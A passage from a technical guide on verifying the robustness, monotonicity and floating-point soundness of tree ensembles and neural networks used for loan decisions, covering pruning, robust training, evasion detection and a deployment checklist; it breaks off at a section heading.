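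Networks have one global guarantee that ensembles lack. If a network's score changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, then no change of size ε can reverse a decision whose score is more than Lε from zero. The calculation for the small loan network used this guarantee with L = 0.75. Chandra and colleagues prove that such a limit also caps the size of every glitch at L/2. An ensemble has no finite L because its output jumps. For a large network, though, a tight value of L is hard to compute, and with a loose one, almost no scores may be far enough from zero for the guarantee to apply. The guarantee is also less helpful for a feature like sex, which changes by a full unit.

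### Building monotonicity in

Chandra and colleagues knew of no tool that checks an ensemble for monotonicity. They sampled 10,000 random points in each of ten models and found violations at 0.6% to 35% of the points. In principle, the two-copy integer program could do the check by requiring the second applicant to earn more and searching for a case where the first still scores higher.

A bank can avoid this search by training the model to be monotone, which XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn all support. Suppose the score must never fall as income rises. When XGBoost evaluates a split on income, it rejects the split if the low-income side would get the higher value. If it accepts the split, the midpoint between the two sides' values becomes an upper limit for all later leaves on the low-income side and a lower limit for all later leaves on the high-income side. Every tree, and therefore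 their sum, is then monotone in income.

The bank can check this without trusting the training software. In each tree, it can compare every pair of leaves whose boxes overlap in all features except income, and confirm that the leaf for higher incomes has at least as high a value. A tree with 64 leaves has 2,016 pairs, so 100 such trees require about 200,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

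Requiring every tree to be monotone is stricter than necessary. For low-income applicants, Tree 3 of the loan model gives −2 if their debts are low and +0.5 if they are high, so its output rises with debt. Tree 2's output falls by the same 2.5 points at the same threshold, which makes the total monotone. Training with this constraint would never produce Tree 3, and on some datasets the lost flexibility will reduce accuracy.

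Monotonicity in income also rules out every glitch in income, but the decision can still jump at a threshold. Monotonicity is the wrong requirement for features whose true effect changes direction, as the effect of age may. A ReLU network can also be monotone by construction, for example if every weight between the feature and the score is zero or positive.

A sensitivity check for a protected feature is unnecessary if the model doesn't take that feature as an input, though the model may still use other features that reveal it.

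### Violations where no real person lies

Varshney and colleagues give two examples of sensitivity to sex in a model trained on census records. The ordinary search found an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay. The search near real data found a self-employed 46-year-old with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week. The second example sounds more plausible, but both the male and female versions of this person are listed as "husband". The example also pairs the doctorate with the numerical code for a bachelor's degree.

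As with other impossible rows, the bank should add the missing conditions that the two education columns agree and that a change of sex also changes "husband" to "wife". The second condition can reveal violations as well as remove them, because a model that ignores the sex column could still treat husbands and wives differently. Such a model would pass a check that changes only the sex column.

A counterexample with an impossible value can still be useful. In the breast cancer example, one fixed feature is a standard error of −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The model's thresholds for this feature come from the training data, so they should all be positive, and a small positive value below the lowest threshold would give the same three predictions. The bank or hospital should search the whole box around a counterexample for values a real person could have, starting with the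 nearest real record.

The violation counts if the box contains people who could exist, even if they are absent from the data. Chandra and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that most glitches arise where training data is scarce. The model's behavior there is largely accidental, and the next applicant or a fraudster may be the first to encounter it.

The bank can retrain the model or stop using it for such cases. For example, the program could send a loan officer every application that reports more than 80 hours of work a week. The verifier may then leave those applications out of the requirement, because the deployed program never uses the model to decide them.

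## Training and pruning an ensemble so that it can be verified

When a check times out, the bank can give the verifier more time, count the case as undecided, or change the model. Monotonicity constraints are one way to change the model. They enforce the requirement during training, so the verifier doesn't have to search for violations afterwards. Other methods make the model smaller, give it a structure that is easy to check, or make it more robust.

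A model can meet any one of these aims without meeting the others, though people often treat them as one. VoTE's running times on two boosted ensembles of the same size differed by hours, so size alone doesn't determine how long a check takes. Robustness doesn't guarantee a quick check either, since Kantchelian and colleagues' solver did not finish on an ensemble they had retrained to resist attacks.

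### Keeping thresholds apart

The crude method of adding up the value of each tree's worst reachable leaf raises false alarms when no single applicant can reach all those leaves. Each leaf is reachable on its own, so they can conflict only if a permitted change to one feature can affect several trees.

Large-spread ensembles rule this out by requiring that, for every feature, thresholds in different trees differ by more than twice the permitted change. If income may change by *k* in either direction, its possible values span a range of 2*k*, which cannot contain thresholds from two different trees. A change in income can therefore affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees must then use different features, so the attacker can combine them without interference. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart, because the verifier already examines each tree's leaves as a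 whole.

The loan model fails this condition for any permitted change, because Trees 2 and 3 both split debt at 40. If we move Tree 3's debt split to 50, the debt thresholds are 10 apart and the income thresholds, 30 and 35, are 5 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for changes below 2.5.

If the income and debt of our earlier applicant (36 and 38) can each change by up to 2, the worst leaves are +1, −1 and −2, which add up to −2. This sum was a false alarm in the original model, but in the new one an applicant with income 34 and debt 40 actually scores −2. If the changes are at most 1.5, debt cannot reach 40, so the sum is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the approval is safe.

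The new model is easier to check but worse in other ways. The old model approved this applicant for all changes of up to 6, while the new one does so only for changes below 2. The new model also rejects someone with income 32 and debt 45 but approves the same person with debt 55. Moving thresholds changes decisions, so the bank has to measure accuracy again.

### How much faster the check becomes

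*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* begins with forests in which each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. An attacker has to flip just over half of the trees and does best to choose the ones that need the smallest changes. Suppose five trees vote for approval, and flipping them takes changes of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, each to a different feature. The attacker needs only the three smallest changes, which together have size 2 under L-infinity, 5 under L1 and √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 under L2. For any of these norms, the verifier only has to traverse each tree once and sort the results.

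Boosted trees are harder because their outputs differ in size, so a tree that is easy to affect may change the total much less than one that is difficult to affect. Under L-infinity the attacker can move all features at once and doesn't have to choose between trees, so the crude method gives the exact answer. Under the other norms the attacker has to divide a shared budget among the trees, which is the knapsack problem again.

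Calzavara and colleagues solve it by going through the trees one at a time and recording the largest loss of score for each amount of the attacker's budget. If an attacker may change three features, checking an ensemble of 100 trees with depth 6 takes on the order of 100 × 3 × 64 = 19,200 steps. For the L1 and L2 norms, the program must first convert distances into whole numbers. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the method sound but causes some false alarms.

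In the table, N is the number of nodes in the ensemble, m the number of trees, D their depth and k the number of features that may change.

| Large-spread ensemble | L-infinity | L0 | L1 or L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | N + m log m | N + m log m | N + m log m |
| Boosted | N | NP-hard, about m × k × 2^D | NP-hard, fast with coarse rounding |

None of this helps with verifying sensitivity, which is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles of one-split trees. The hardness proof uses each feature in only one tree, so the ensembles it constructs are large-spread for any permitted change.

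### Training a large-spread ensemble

Choosing suitable trees from an ordinary forest doesn't work. In the experiments of *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, any two trees already violated the condition, probably because many trees split the most useful features at the same thresholds. The training program therefore moves thresholds as well:

1. Train an ordinary random forest with several times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random.
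2. Find the remaining tree that conflicts with the chosen trees on the fewest features.
3. Push each pair of conflicting thresholds apart by a random amount, and repeat until no conflict remains.
4. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, discard the new tree and try another.

The program can run out of trees before it reaches the required number. Dividing the features into groups and training a separate forest on each group makes this less likely, because trees that share no features cannot conflict.

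For boosting, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees may not split the same feature too close to it. Boosting suits this restriction because each new tree can correct errors that the restriction caused in earlier ones. The table shows test accuracy for L-infinity changes, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and large-spread training on the right.

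| Data | Permitted change | Majority-vote forest | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.01 | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| Fashion images | 0.015 | 96% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% → 85% | 99% → 99% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% → 88% | not tested |

With boosting, the restriction caused no measurable loss under L-infinity and a loss of at most three percentage points under L0 and L1. Calzavara and colleagues compared verification times on 500 test cases, using large-spread and ordinary boosted ensembles of equal size. For the largest change to the fashion images, their verifier took 4 seconds and Silva took 3,448. For the smallest change to the digits, Silva took 1 second and the new verifier took 13. The large-spread restriction thus makes an ensemble easy to verify by design, though an ordinary ensemble may also happen to be easy.

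Robustness usually rose as well, which Calzavara and colleagues treat as a by-product. But on the fashion images, with an L1 change of 0.15, robustness fell from 72% to 66%.

These datasets have between 254 and 784 features, many more than a typical loan file. If a bank scales income to between 0 and 1 and permits changes of 0.03, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.06 apart, so at most 17 trees can split on income. A yes-or-no column has only one useful threshold, so only one tree can split on it. The bank can exempt features that its requirement holds fixed from the spacing rule, because no permitted change can cause a conflict there.

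The closest evidence for small tables comes from two Twitter spam datasets with 15 and 25 features. Calzavara and colleagues checked three requirements that limit how far the score can move, two of which let the attacker change only features that are easy to manipulate. Accuracy fell by at most two points, and checking 63,401 test cases took no more than 12 seconds. At that speed, a bank could check every new applicant when deciding, instead of relying on certificates for test applicants. However, the bank must choose the permitted change before training, and allowing a larger change later may require a new model.

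### Compressing an ensemble with LOP

In 2025, Devos and colleagues published a different approach, LOP (Level-wise Optimization and Pruning), which shrinks a trained ensemble by removing trees and subtrees and adjusting the remaining leaves. They shrink the ensemble partly because verification time often grows exponentially with its size. Gerlach and colleagues' timings were also much shorter with fewer trees.

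Devos, Oruç and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Ensemble Compression for Interpretability*, describe the steps for what appears to be an early version of LOP. The program works down the trees one level at a time. At each level it rewrites the ensemble's score as

score(x) = b₀ + Σ (cₙ × fₙ(x) + bₙ),

where the sum covers the nodes *n* at that level that the input passes through, and fₙ(x) is the leaf value it reaches below node *n*. At first every cₙ is 1 and every bₙ is 0. The program then does the following:

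1. Refit all the coefficients cₙ and constants bₙ together on the data, with an L1 penalty on their size. This penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.
2. Where cₙ is zero, replace everything below the node with a single leaf of value bₙ. If the node is the root, the whole tree disappears into the constant b₀.
3. Elsewhere, multiply the leaf values below the node by cₙ and add bₙ.
4. Move down one level and repeat, keeping the loss of performance on validation data within a set limit.

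Fitting all the trees together allows a change in one tree to offset a change in another. Suppose the program replaces Tree 3's debt split in the original loan model with a leaf of −0.75. An applicant with income 32 and debt 45 would then score 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75 and be rejected, although the original model approves them. Raising Tree 2's lower leaf from −1 to 0 brings the score to 0.25 and restores the approval. With both changes, the model has one leaf fewer and makes the same decision as the original for every applicant.

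LOP does not guarantee such a result. The 2025 experiments covered 14 two-class datasets and allowed performance to fall by up to 0.5 percentage points on validation data. According to slides by Devos and colleagues, LOP made XGBoost models 50 times smaller, compared with 33 times for the best of four rivals. No method lost more than 0.6 points. The paper's abstract says that LOP's compression is often 10 to 100 times better than that of competing methods, which must refer to weaker rivals or to individual datasets.

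A compressed model can be almost as accurate as the original and still change many decisions. If the original is right for 90% of applicants and the compressed one for 89.5%, the two could disagree on as many as 20.5%, because they may be wrong about different people.

### Pruning without changing any decision

Emine, Forel and colleagues, in *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2025), remove trees from an ensemble and reweight the rest so that every possible input keeps its predicted class. In their program, FIPE, a pruner finds the fewest trees, with suitable weights, that reproduce the original decisions on a list of inputs. An oracle uses integer programming to search the whole input space for an input on which the pruned and original ensembles disagree. If it finds one, the input joins the list and the pruner runs again. If it proves that none exists, the two ensembles are functionally identical.

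On the original loan model, the program could proceed like this:

| Inputs on the list (income, debt) | Pruner keeps | Oracle finds |
|---|---|---|
| (36, 38) | Tree 2 | (20, 30), which Tree 2 wrongly approves |
| (36, 38), (20, 30) | Tree 3 | (20, 50), which Tree 3 wrongly approves |
| (36, 38), (20, 30), (20, 50) | Tree 1 | no disagreement |

Tree 1 alone rejects incomes below 30 and approves the rest, exactly as the three trees do together.

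Emine and colleagues tested FIPE on 11 datasets with AdaBoost, an older boosting method. It cut ensembles of 1,000 trees to 79 on average with the same accuracy. On FICO's credit data, a faster version that doesn't guarantee the smallest ensemble kept 18 trees and took 24 minutes. The slowest dataset took about seven and a half hours. When two older pruning methods had to produce ensembles of the same sizes, they matched the original decisions on an average of only 83% to 88% of the test data.

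The oracle's task is itself a hard verification problem, since it compares two models over all inputs. If a bank's checks on single applicants time out, the oracle may time out too. But the bank prunes only once, and the smaller ensemble can then save time on thousands of checks.

Two papers from 2026 achieve more compression by giving up the guarantee for some inputs. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) requires the pruned ensemble to match the original's decisions only on plausible inputs. It estimates from the data how likely each combination of values is, then sets a cutoff so that a new input from the same population counts as plausible with probability at least 1 − α. On diabetes data with 30 XGBoost trees of depth 2, FIPE removed 17% of the trees, while PINE removed 23% with α = 0.05 and 55% with α = 0.8. With α = 0.8, 98.3% of the test predictions stayed the same, but the guarantee may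 cover only a fifth of future patients.

Some of the inputs that PINE ignores are impossible, such as a census row that combines preschool education with 13.5 years of schooling, or a criminal-records row with both no prior offenses and more than three. A bank could define its valid inputs to exclude such rows and still keep the guarantee for every real applicant.

PINE removes a smaller share of the trees when they are deeper. With 30 trees and α = 0.8, it removed an average of 67% of the trees across 12 datasets at depth 2. At depth 5 it removed 34% on average, and almost none on half of the datasets. The average time rose from 4 seconds to 16 minutes.

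PACE (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) first adds new trees to the ensemble and then prunes it. It trains each new tree to lower the total weight that the ensemble needs to reproduce the original decisions, so the pruner has better trees to choose from. The bank can limit the guarantee to plausible inputs, to inputs that the original model decides by a clear margin, or to both. With both limits, PACE reduced random forests of 25 to 100 trees with depth 2 to between one and six trees, which took from 6 seconds to more than seven hours. On the FICO data, a forest of 100 trees shrank to 58 under the strict guarantee and to 3 when the guarantee excluded decisions with a small margin.

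### Whether a certificate for the pruned model covers the original

A robustness certificate carries over to the original model if the two models agree everywhere in the box that it covers.

| Method | Guaranteed agreement | Does the certificate carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| LOP | none | no |
| FIPE | all inputs | yes |
| PINE | plausible inputs | only if the whole box is plausible |
| PACE | inputs that meet the chosen limits | only if the whole box meets them |

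PINE needs more than a plausible applicant, because the permitted changes may lead to implausible inputs, and a fraudster can choose those on purpose. PACE's exemption for small margins creates a similar problem. Counterexamples often lie just across a decision boundary, where the original model's margin may be small, so pruning may have removed the counterexamples that the check should find. Both methods also depend on the oracle finishing, because failing to find a disagreement before time runs out doesn't prove that there is none.

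Even FIPE preserves only the decisions, not the scores. Tree 1 alone gives every approved applicant a total of 1, or 73% confidence, while the original model's confidence ranges from 62% to 97%. Proofs about sensitivity carry over if they concern only the decision, but proofs about monotone scores, glitches or decisions above a confidence threshold do not.

The bank can avoid all these conditions by deploying the model it verified. After compressing with LOP, it should test the compressed model's accuracy and fairness again and verify that version. Functionally identical pruning is most useful when the original model has to stay in service, for example because a regulator has already approved it.

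### Training for robustness

Compression and large-spread training are not designed to make a model robust, so a verifier may quickly prove that the resulting model is fragile. The early remedy was adversarial boosting, which Kantchelian and colleagues used to retrain their digit model. It adds altered examples to the training data as the ensemble grows, but it may protect only against the kind of alteration used in training.

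Later methods account for an attacker when choosing each split. Suppose three past borrowers with incomes of 20, 24 and 29 defaulted, and three with incomes of 31, 42 and 45 repaid. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 30 and classifies all six correctly. But if incomes may be wrong by up to 5, the borrowers at 29 and 31 can both cross it, so only four decisions are certain to stay correct. A threshold of 36.5 misclassifies the borrower at 31, but no permitted error moves anyone across it, so five decisions are correct with or without an attack. Robust training chooses 36.5 over 30 because it scores each split by its worst case.

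Such a split reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, as certified training does for neural networks. Robust training may also speed up verification, since VoTE ran much faster on the more robust of its two equally large ensembles. Gerlach and colleagues trained robust trees with several methods and found no correlation between training time and verification time. A bank should therefore include a sample of verification runs when it compares training methods. It should also use the same permitted change in training as in the requirement.

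### Detecting attacks on a deployed model

Some decisions will still lack a proof, and for these the bank can check the application for signs of manipulation when it arrives. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2023), from the KU Leuven group, proposes a method that examines the combination of leaves an input reaches, called its output configuration. An altered input may reach leaves that are common individually but rarely occur together.

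Suppose all the bank's earlier applicants with incomes from 30 to 35 had debts below 40. A new applicant with income 31 and debt 42 gets +1, −1 and +0.5 from the three trees of the original loan model. Many earlier applicants reached each of these leaves, but none reached all three. In a large ensemble, the program counts the trees in which the new applicant reaches a different leaf from the most similar earlier applicant with the same predicted class. If the count is unusually high, the bank can send the application to a loan officer.

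This method works on an existing ensemble without retraining it, and takes far less computation than a search through all permitted changes. It will also flag honest applicants with unusual finances, so the bank has to choose a cutoff that keeps the number of flagged applications manageable for its loan officers. The method will not flag an attack that leads to a common combination of leaves, so the bank cannot treat an unflagged decision as certified.

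## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed program

A certificate describes a mathematical function, which the bank's program may not compute exactly. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a computer rounds many of its results. The rounding error is usually far too small to matter, but it can reverse a decision when an input is very close to a threshold or a score is very close to zero.

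### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, a significand, which contains its leading digits, and an exponent, which sets its scale. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about 7 decimal digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53, or about 16 decimal digits. Most decimal fractions have no exact form in either format, so the computer stores the nearest number available:

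| Format | Stored value of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.10000000149… |
| 64-bit | 0.1000000000000000055… |

Floating-point addition also rounds, so the order of additions can change the result. Tsao and Talbot give the example of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

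### How a deployed network can differ from the verified one

Each unit in a network adds up many products. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) points out that library routines, a processor's vector units and accelerator chips may add them in different orders. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on a laptop and on a GPU.

In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues distinguished between bounding a network's exact output, which real arithmetic would give, and bounding the output that the deployed program computes. A bank needs the bound on the computed output. Slides from Continental (2026), an automotive company, illustrate the gap with a sum whose exact value is 2⁵³ + 2. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ changes nothing, because the result rounds back to 2⁵³. Some verifiers allow for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper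 bounds up, which gives these results:

| Order of addition | Computed sum | Verifier's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

If the verifier computes 1 + 1 first and the deployed program computes 2⁵³ + 1 first, the verifier's bounds contain the exact sum but not the sum the program computes.

Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested reliably bounded the computed output. A supplier can exploit this by building a network that the verifier certifies but that behaves differently in certain computing environments. This is a concern for a bank that buys its model from a vendor.

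Jia and Rinard (2020) had shown earlier, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding can lead to false certificates. They efficiently found inputs for which two verifiers gave wrong guarantees, and concluded that users who wanted sound results had few choices, especially if they ran their networks on accelerators.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The certifier in the experiments is formally verified but assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for three image classifiers, but only at radii of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

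The results were worse when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The search then refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual radii. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests would hardly reveal such tampering. A bank that trains its own network has less reason to worry, but it has no guarantee, because the search could have missed false certificates.

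### Repairs for networks and their costs

Rounding bounds outward is the simplest repair. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) does this for another kind of classifier, switching the rounding direction with a standard C function. PyRAT's developers say their verifier maintains floating-point soundness, in a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tsao and Talbot limit this guarantee to the CPU version. The GPU version relies on the PyTorch library, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. Outward rounding alone also doesn't cover other orders of addition, as the example with 2⁵³ shows.

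Two projects address these gaps. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, rounds outward on a GPU, but they have reported only preliminary results on one benchmark. The slides from Continental announce a verifier that handles changes in the order of addition. Its developers were preparing it for publication in February 2026.

Integer programming can also account for rounding. Yang, Chen and Yin (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, first build an abstract version of the network that allows for rounding errors, then verify it with an exact integer program. Their tool, FMIPVerify, was better at verifying floating-point networks than MIPVerify, an established complete verifier. But Murray notes that the networks used to test FMIPVerify classified images of only 7 × 7 pixels and were about a tenth the size of those in Murray's own experiments.

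Another approach is to translate the network into C and give the code to a general program verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems for such tools, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Existing verifiers solve few of them, and some of their answers are wrong.

Murray's repair is much cheaper. Like the global guarantee for networks, the original check relies on a limit L on how fast scores can change. It certifies a radius ε if the predicted class's lead *m* over each rival is greater than Lε. Murray also subtracts two bounds on the rounding error:

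m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ covers the error at the original input, and E₂ covers the error at any permitted input. For our applicant with income 36 and debt 38, the small loan network gives a score of 2, and L is about 0.56 under the L2 norm. With a radius of 3.5, the original check leaves a margin of 2 − 0.56 × 3.5 = 0.04. The certificate still holds if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.04.

The table shows the share of test cases certified for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each case in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

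| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| HIGGS (28 features) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

HIGGS is the closest of these to a loan dataset because it consists of rows of numerical features. The network in the table has 1,024 units per layer, and Murray certified all 500,000 test cases on a laptop at about 4 milliseconds each, or 14 milliseconds when the measurements are included. With 128 units per layer, including rounding lowered the certified share by only 0.42 percentage points, so it might also lower the share very little for a small loan network.

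Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of cases the method could certify for networks running in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it could not certify any. The method covers input changes measured in L2 distance and fully connected ReLU networks, but not programs that fuse several operations into one or use specialized accelerators. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

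### Comparing a value with a threshold

Comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so the verifier and the deployed program always take the same branch of a tree if they use the same values and thresholds in the same format. Errors arise when one of them converts a number and the other doesn't.

Suppose a tree sends values below 0.1 to the left and all others to the right, and stores its threshold as a 32-bit number. An applicant's value of 0.1 can then go either way:

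| Applicant's value | Stored threshold | Below the threshold? | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit: 0.1000000000000000055… | 0.10000000149… | yes | left |
| 32-bit: 0.10000000149… | 0.10000000149… | no | right |

The same thing can happen in the loan model if the bank divides all incomes by 200. The threshold of 30 becomes 0.15, which the 32-bit format rounds up to about 0.150000006. If the program keeps an income of exactly 30 as a 64-bit 0.15, the income is below the threshold, so the total is −2.5 and the program rejects the applicant. If the program converts the income to 32 bits before comparing, the total is 0.5 and the applicant gets the loan.

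Rounding also affects large whole numbers. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it represents only even ones. A tutorial in the XGBoost documentation stores dates as numbers and trains a tree that splits at 20180132. The date 20180131 is below this threshold, but XGBoost rounds it to 20180132 and sends it to the branch for values at or above the threshold.

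Rounding can also move a threshold down. The R software project tidymodels describes a model that stores 6.226 as 6.2259998. A database that compares the original 6.226 with this threshold applies a different rule than the model's own software does. Rounded data and data with few distinct values are most at risk, because many of their values lie exactly on thresholds.

A verifier can handle these conversions by rounding both ends of each interval in the permitted box exactly as the deployed program would. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so every permitted value, once rounded, lies between the rounded ends. A proof for the rounded box therefore covers every input in the original box, as long as the thresholds are also in the program's format.

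Counterexamples also need to be checked against the deployed program. A verifier working with real numbers might report that an applicant with a scaled income of 0.14999999999 is rejected. The 32-bit program rounds this value up to the stored threshold and approves the applicant, so the report is a false alarm.

### Adding up the leaves

A program can take the correct branch at every step and still compute the wrong total. Suppose three trees give an applicant scores of 1, 0.00000001 and −1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to 1, so adding the scores in this order gives zero and the bank rejects the applicant. Adding 1 and −1 first leaves 0.00000001, which is positive, so the bank approves the applicant.

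Converting a model to another program can change the order in which its leaf values are added. A user of the model converter Treelite reported that a converted XGBoost model gave different scores (juliuscoburger, 2024), and a maintainer replied that Treelite's prediction code may add the leaves in a different order. The differences can grow when some values are much larger than others.

A standard bound limits the error for any order of addition. For *n* numbers v₁ to vₙ, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

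(n − 1) × u × (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|),

where *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in 32-bit arithmetic. For 100 trees whose leaves are no larger than 0.5 in size, this is 99 × 0.00000006 × 50, or about 0.0003. If a verifier proves that the exact total stays above 0.0003, the program's total will be positive whatever order it uses. In 64-bit arithmetic, the bound is less than a trillionth.

The bank can also eliminate the error by rounding the leaves before verification. If every leaf is a multiple of 1/1,024 and their absolute values add up to less than 16,384, the 32-bit format can represent every intermediate sum exactly, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The same rule applies to any constant that the model adds to its predictions. Rounding the leaves changes the model, so the bank has to test the model's accuracy again.

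### What tree libraries and verifiers do

XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers for inputs, thresholds, leaf values and calculations. scikit-learn converts inputs to 32 bits but keeps thresholds and leaf values in 64. According to tidymodels, LightGBM and CatBoost also convert their training data to 32 bits and keep leaf values in 64. tidymodels is a separate project from both libraries, so a bank should check the version it has installed.

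Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani designed VoTE to make the same rounding errors as scikit-learn and CatBoost. VoTE uses 32-bit numbers, and for a random forest it adds up the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. Dividing each output first could give a slightly different result. They say users can easily adapt VoTE to libraries that calculate differently. But scikit-learn and CatBoost keep leaf values in 64 bits, so VoTE's totals may not match theirs exactly, and a certificate still needs a margin to cover the difference.

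The Leuven group's proof that Veritas finds the lowest total assumes exact addition, so a bank should not treat a lower limit barely above zero as a certificate for the deployed program. The same caution applies to limits from integer programming, because the solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of their constraints. SensPB avoids part of the problem because it rounds leaf values in the safe direction.

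CAISAR, a verification platform from the French research organization CEA, includes code that recomputes XGBoost predictions. In the version published by CEA (2025), this code applies the same "less than" test as XGBoost but adds the leaves in 64-bit arithmetic. It also differs in two ways that have nothing to do with rounding:

- It always sends missing values to the left, with a note to check whether they can go right. The tree in XGBoost's tutorial sends them right.
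- It sets the constant in a two-class logistic model to zero, which is correct only if the model's starting probability is 0.5.

A constant missing from the exported model can change a prediction far more than rounding does. In XGBoost's tutorial, the exported tree gives some rows 0.514, while XGBoost itself gives them −0.179. A missing constant apparently causes this difference of about 0.69, which reverses the decision. CAISAR's code only recomputes predictions, so these differences don't prove that its certificates are wrong.

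No one appears to have systematically studied whether tree verifiers remain sound in floating-point arithmetic, as Szász and colleagues did for network verifiers. It is therefore unclear how often a tree verifier certifies a decision that the deployed program would reverse.

### A checklist for deployment

1. **Verify the file that will run.** Include the scaling, the encoding of categories, the treatment of missing values and any constant added to the total. If the bank converts the model to SQL or another language, it should verify the converted version.
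2. **Match the number formats.** Record the format of inputs, thresholds, leaves or weights, and intermediate sums. Convert the ends of the permitted intervals as the program does, and check whether a value equal to a threshold goes left or right.
3. **Compare scores before verifying.** Run the verifier's copy of the model and the deployed program on the same rows, including rows with values exactly on thresholds and on either side of them. Investigate every difference larger than rounding can explain.
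4. **Demand a margin.** For trees, calculate the summation bound and require the certified total to exceed it. Add an allowance for the verifier's own rounding and for any solver tolerance. For networks, use a verifier that includes rounding errors in its bounds.
5. **Fix the order of addition.** Use the same library version, hardware and number of parallel threads in testing and deployment. FPRev, a tool mentioned in *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees*, can infer the order from a compiled program. If the bank cannot fix the order, its margin has to cover every order.
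6. **Replay every counterexample in the deployed program.** The organizers of the 2025 network competition did something similar: they ignored the outputs that tools reported and recomputed them from the inputs with one standard program. If a counterexample fails when replayed, the bank should search its neighborhood before dismissing it, because a nearby input may still violate the requirement.
7. **Repeat the check after changes.** A new processor, library version or number format can change the computed scores even if the model file stays the same.

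## Comparing verification of trees and networks fairly

Published running times can support opposite claims about whether trees or networks are easier to verify. Here are two comparisons of times per test case:

| Ensemble | Network | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data, 4 trees, merging: 0.001 s | Small color photographs, β-CROWN: 118 s | Trees are 100,000 times faster |
| HIGGS data, 300 trees, integer program: 68 min | HIGGS data, 1,024 units per layer, Murray's method: 0.004 s | Networks are a million times faster |

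The breast cancer data has 10 features and each photograph has 3,072 color values, so the difference between the tasks could explain the whole gap. The HIGGS comparison uses the same data, but the integer program finds the exact distance to the nearest counterexample under the L-infinity norm, while Murray's method only checks whether a given L2 radius is safe. Murray's method also left nearly a quarter of the cases uncertified. Merging took only 1.3 seconds on the same ensemble because it certified only a smaller radius.

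### Conditions for a fair comparison

The tree ensemble and the network should be trained for the same task on the same data and have similar accuracy. Accuracy matters because a model that has learned little can be easy to verify. If 90% of past borrowers repaid, for example, a model that approves everyone is 90% accurate, and a verifier can certify all its decisions instantly. Certified training can make networks easier to verify but less accurate, and large-spread training can do the same to ensembles. Comparing a specially trained model of one kind with an ordinary model of the other would therefore be unfair.

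Both models must also be checked against the same requirement, with limits in the original units, because developers often rescale a network's inputs but not an ensemble's. Both verifiers should perform the same task, since checking whether one radius is safe can take far less time than finding the largest safe radius.

Hardware is harder to match because α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a GPU, while the tree verifiers in most experiments ran on CPUs. A machine without a GPU puts the network verifier at a disadvantage, but a GPU server includes an expensive chip that the tree verifier doesn't use. A reasonable compromise is to run each tool on the machine that suits it best, as long as the machines cost the same.

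Finally, the comparison must count timeouts. Suppose a verifier solves the cases of 90 out of 100 applicants in one second each and times out on the other ten after an hour, leaving them unresolved. The average time is one second over the solved cases but about six minutes over all 100.

### Tree policies that imitate neural ones

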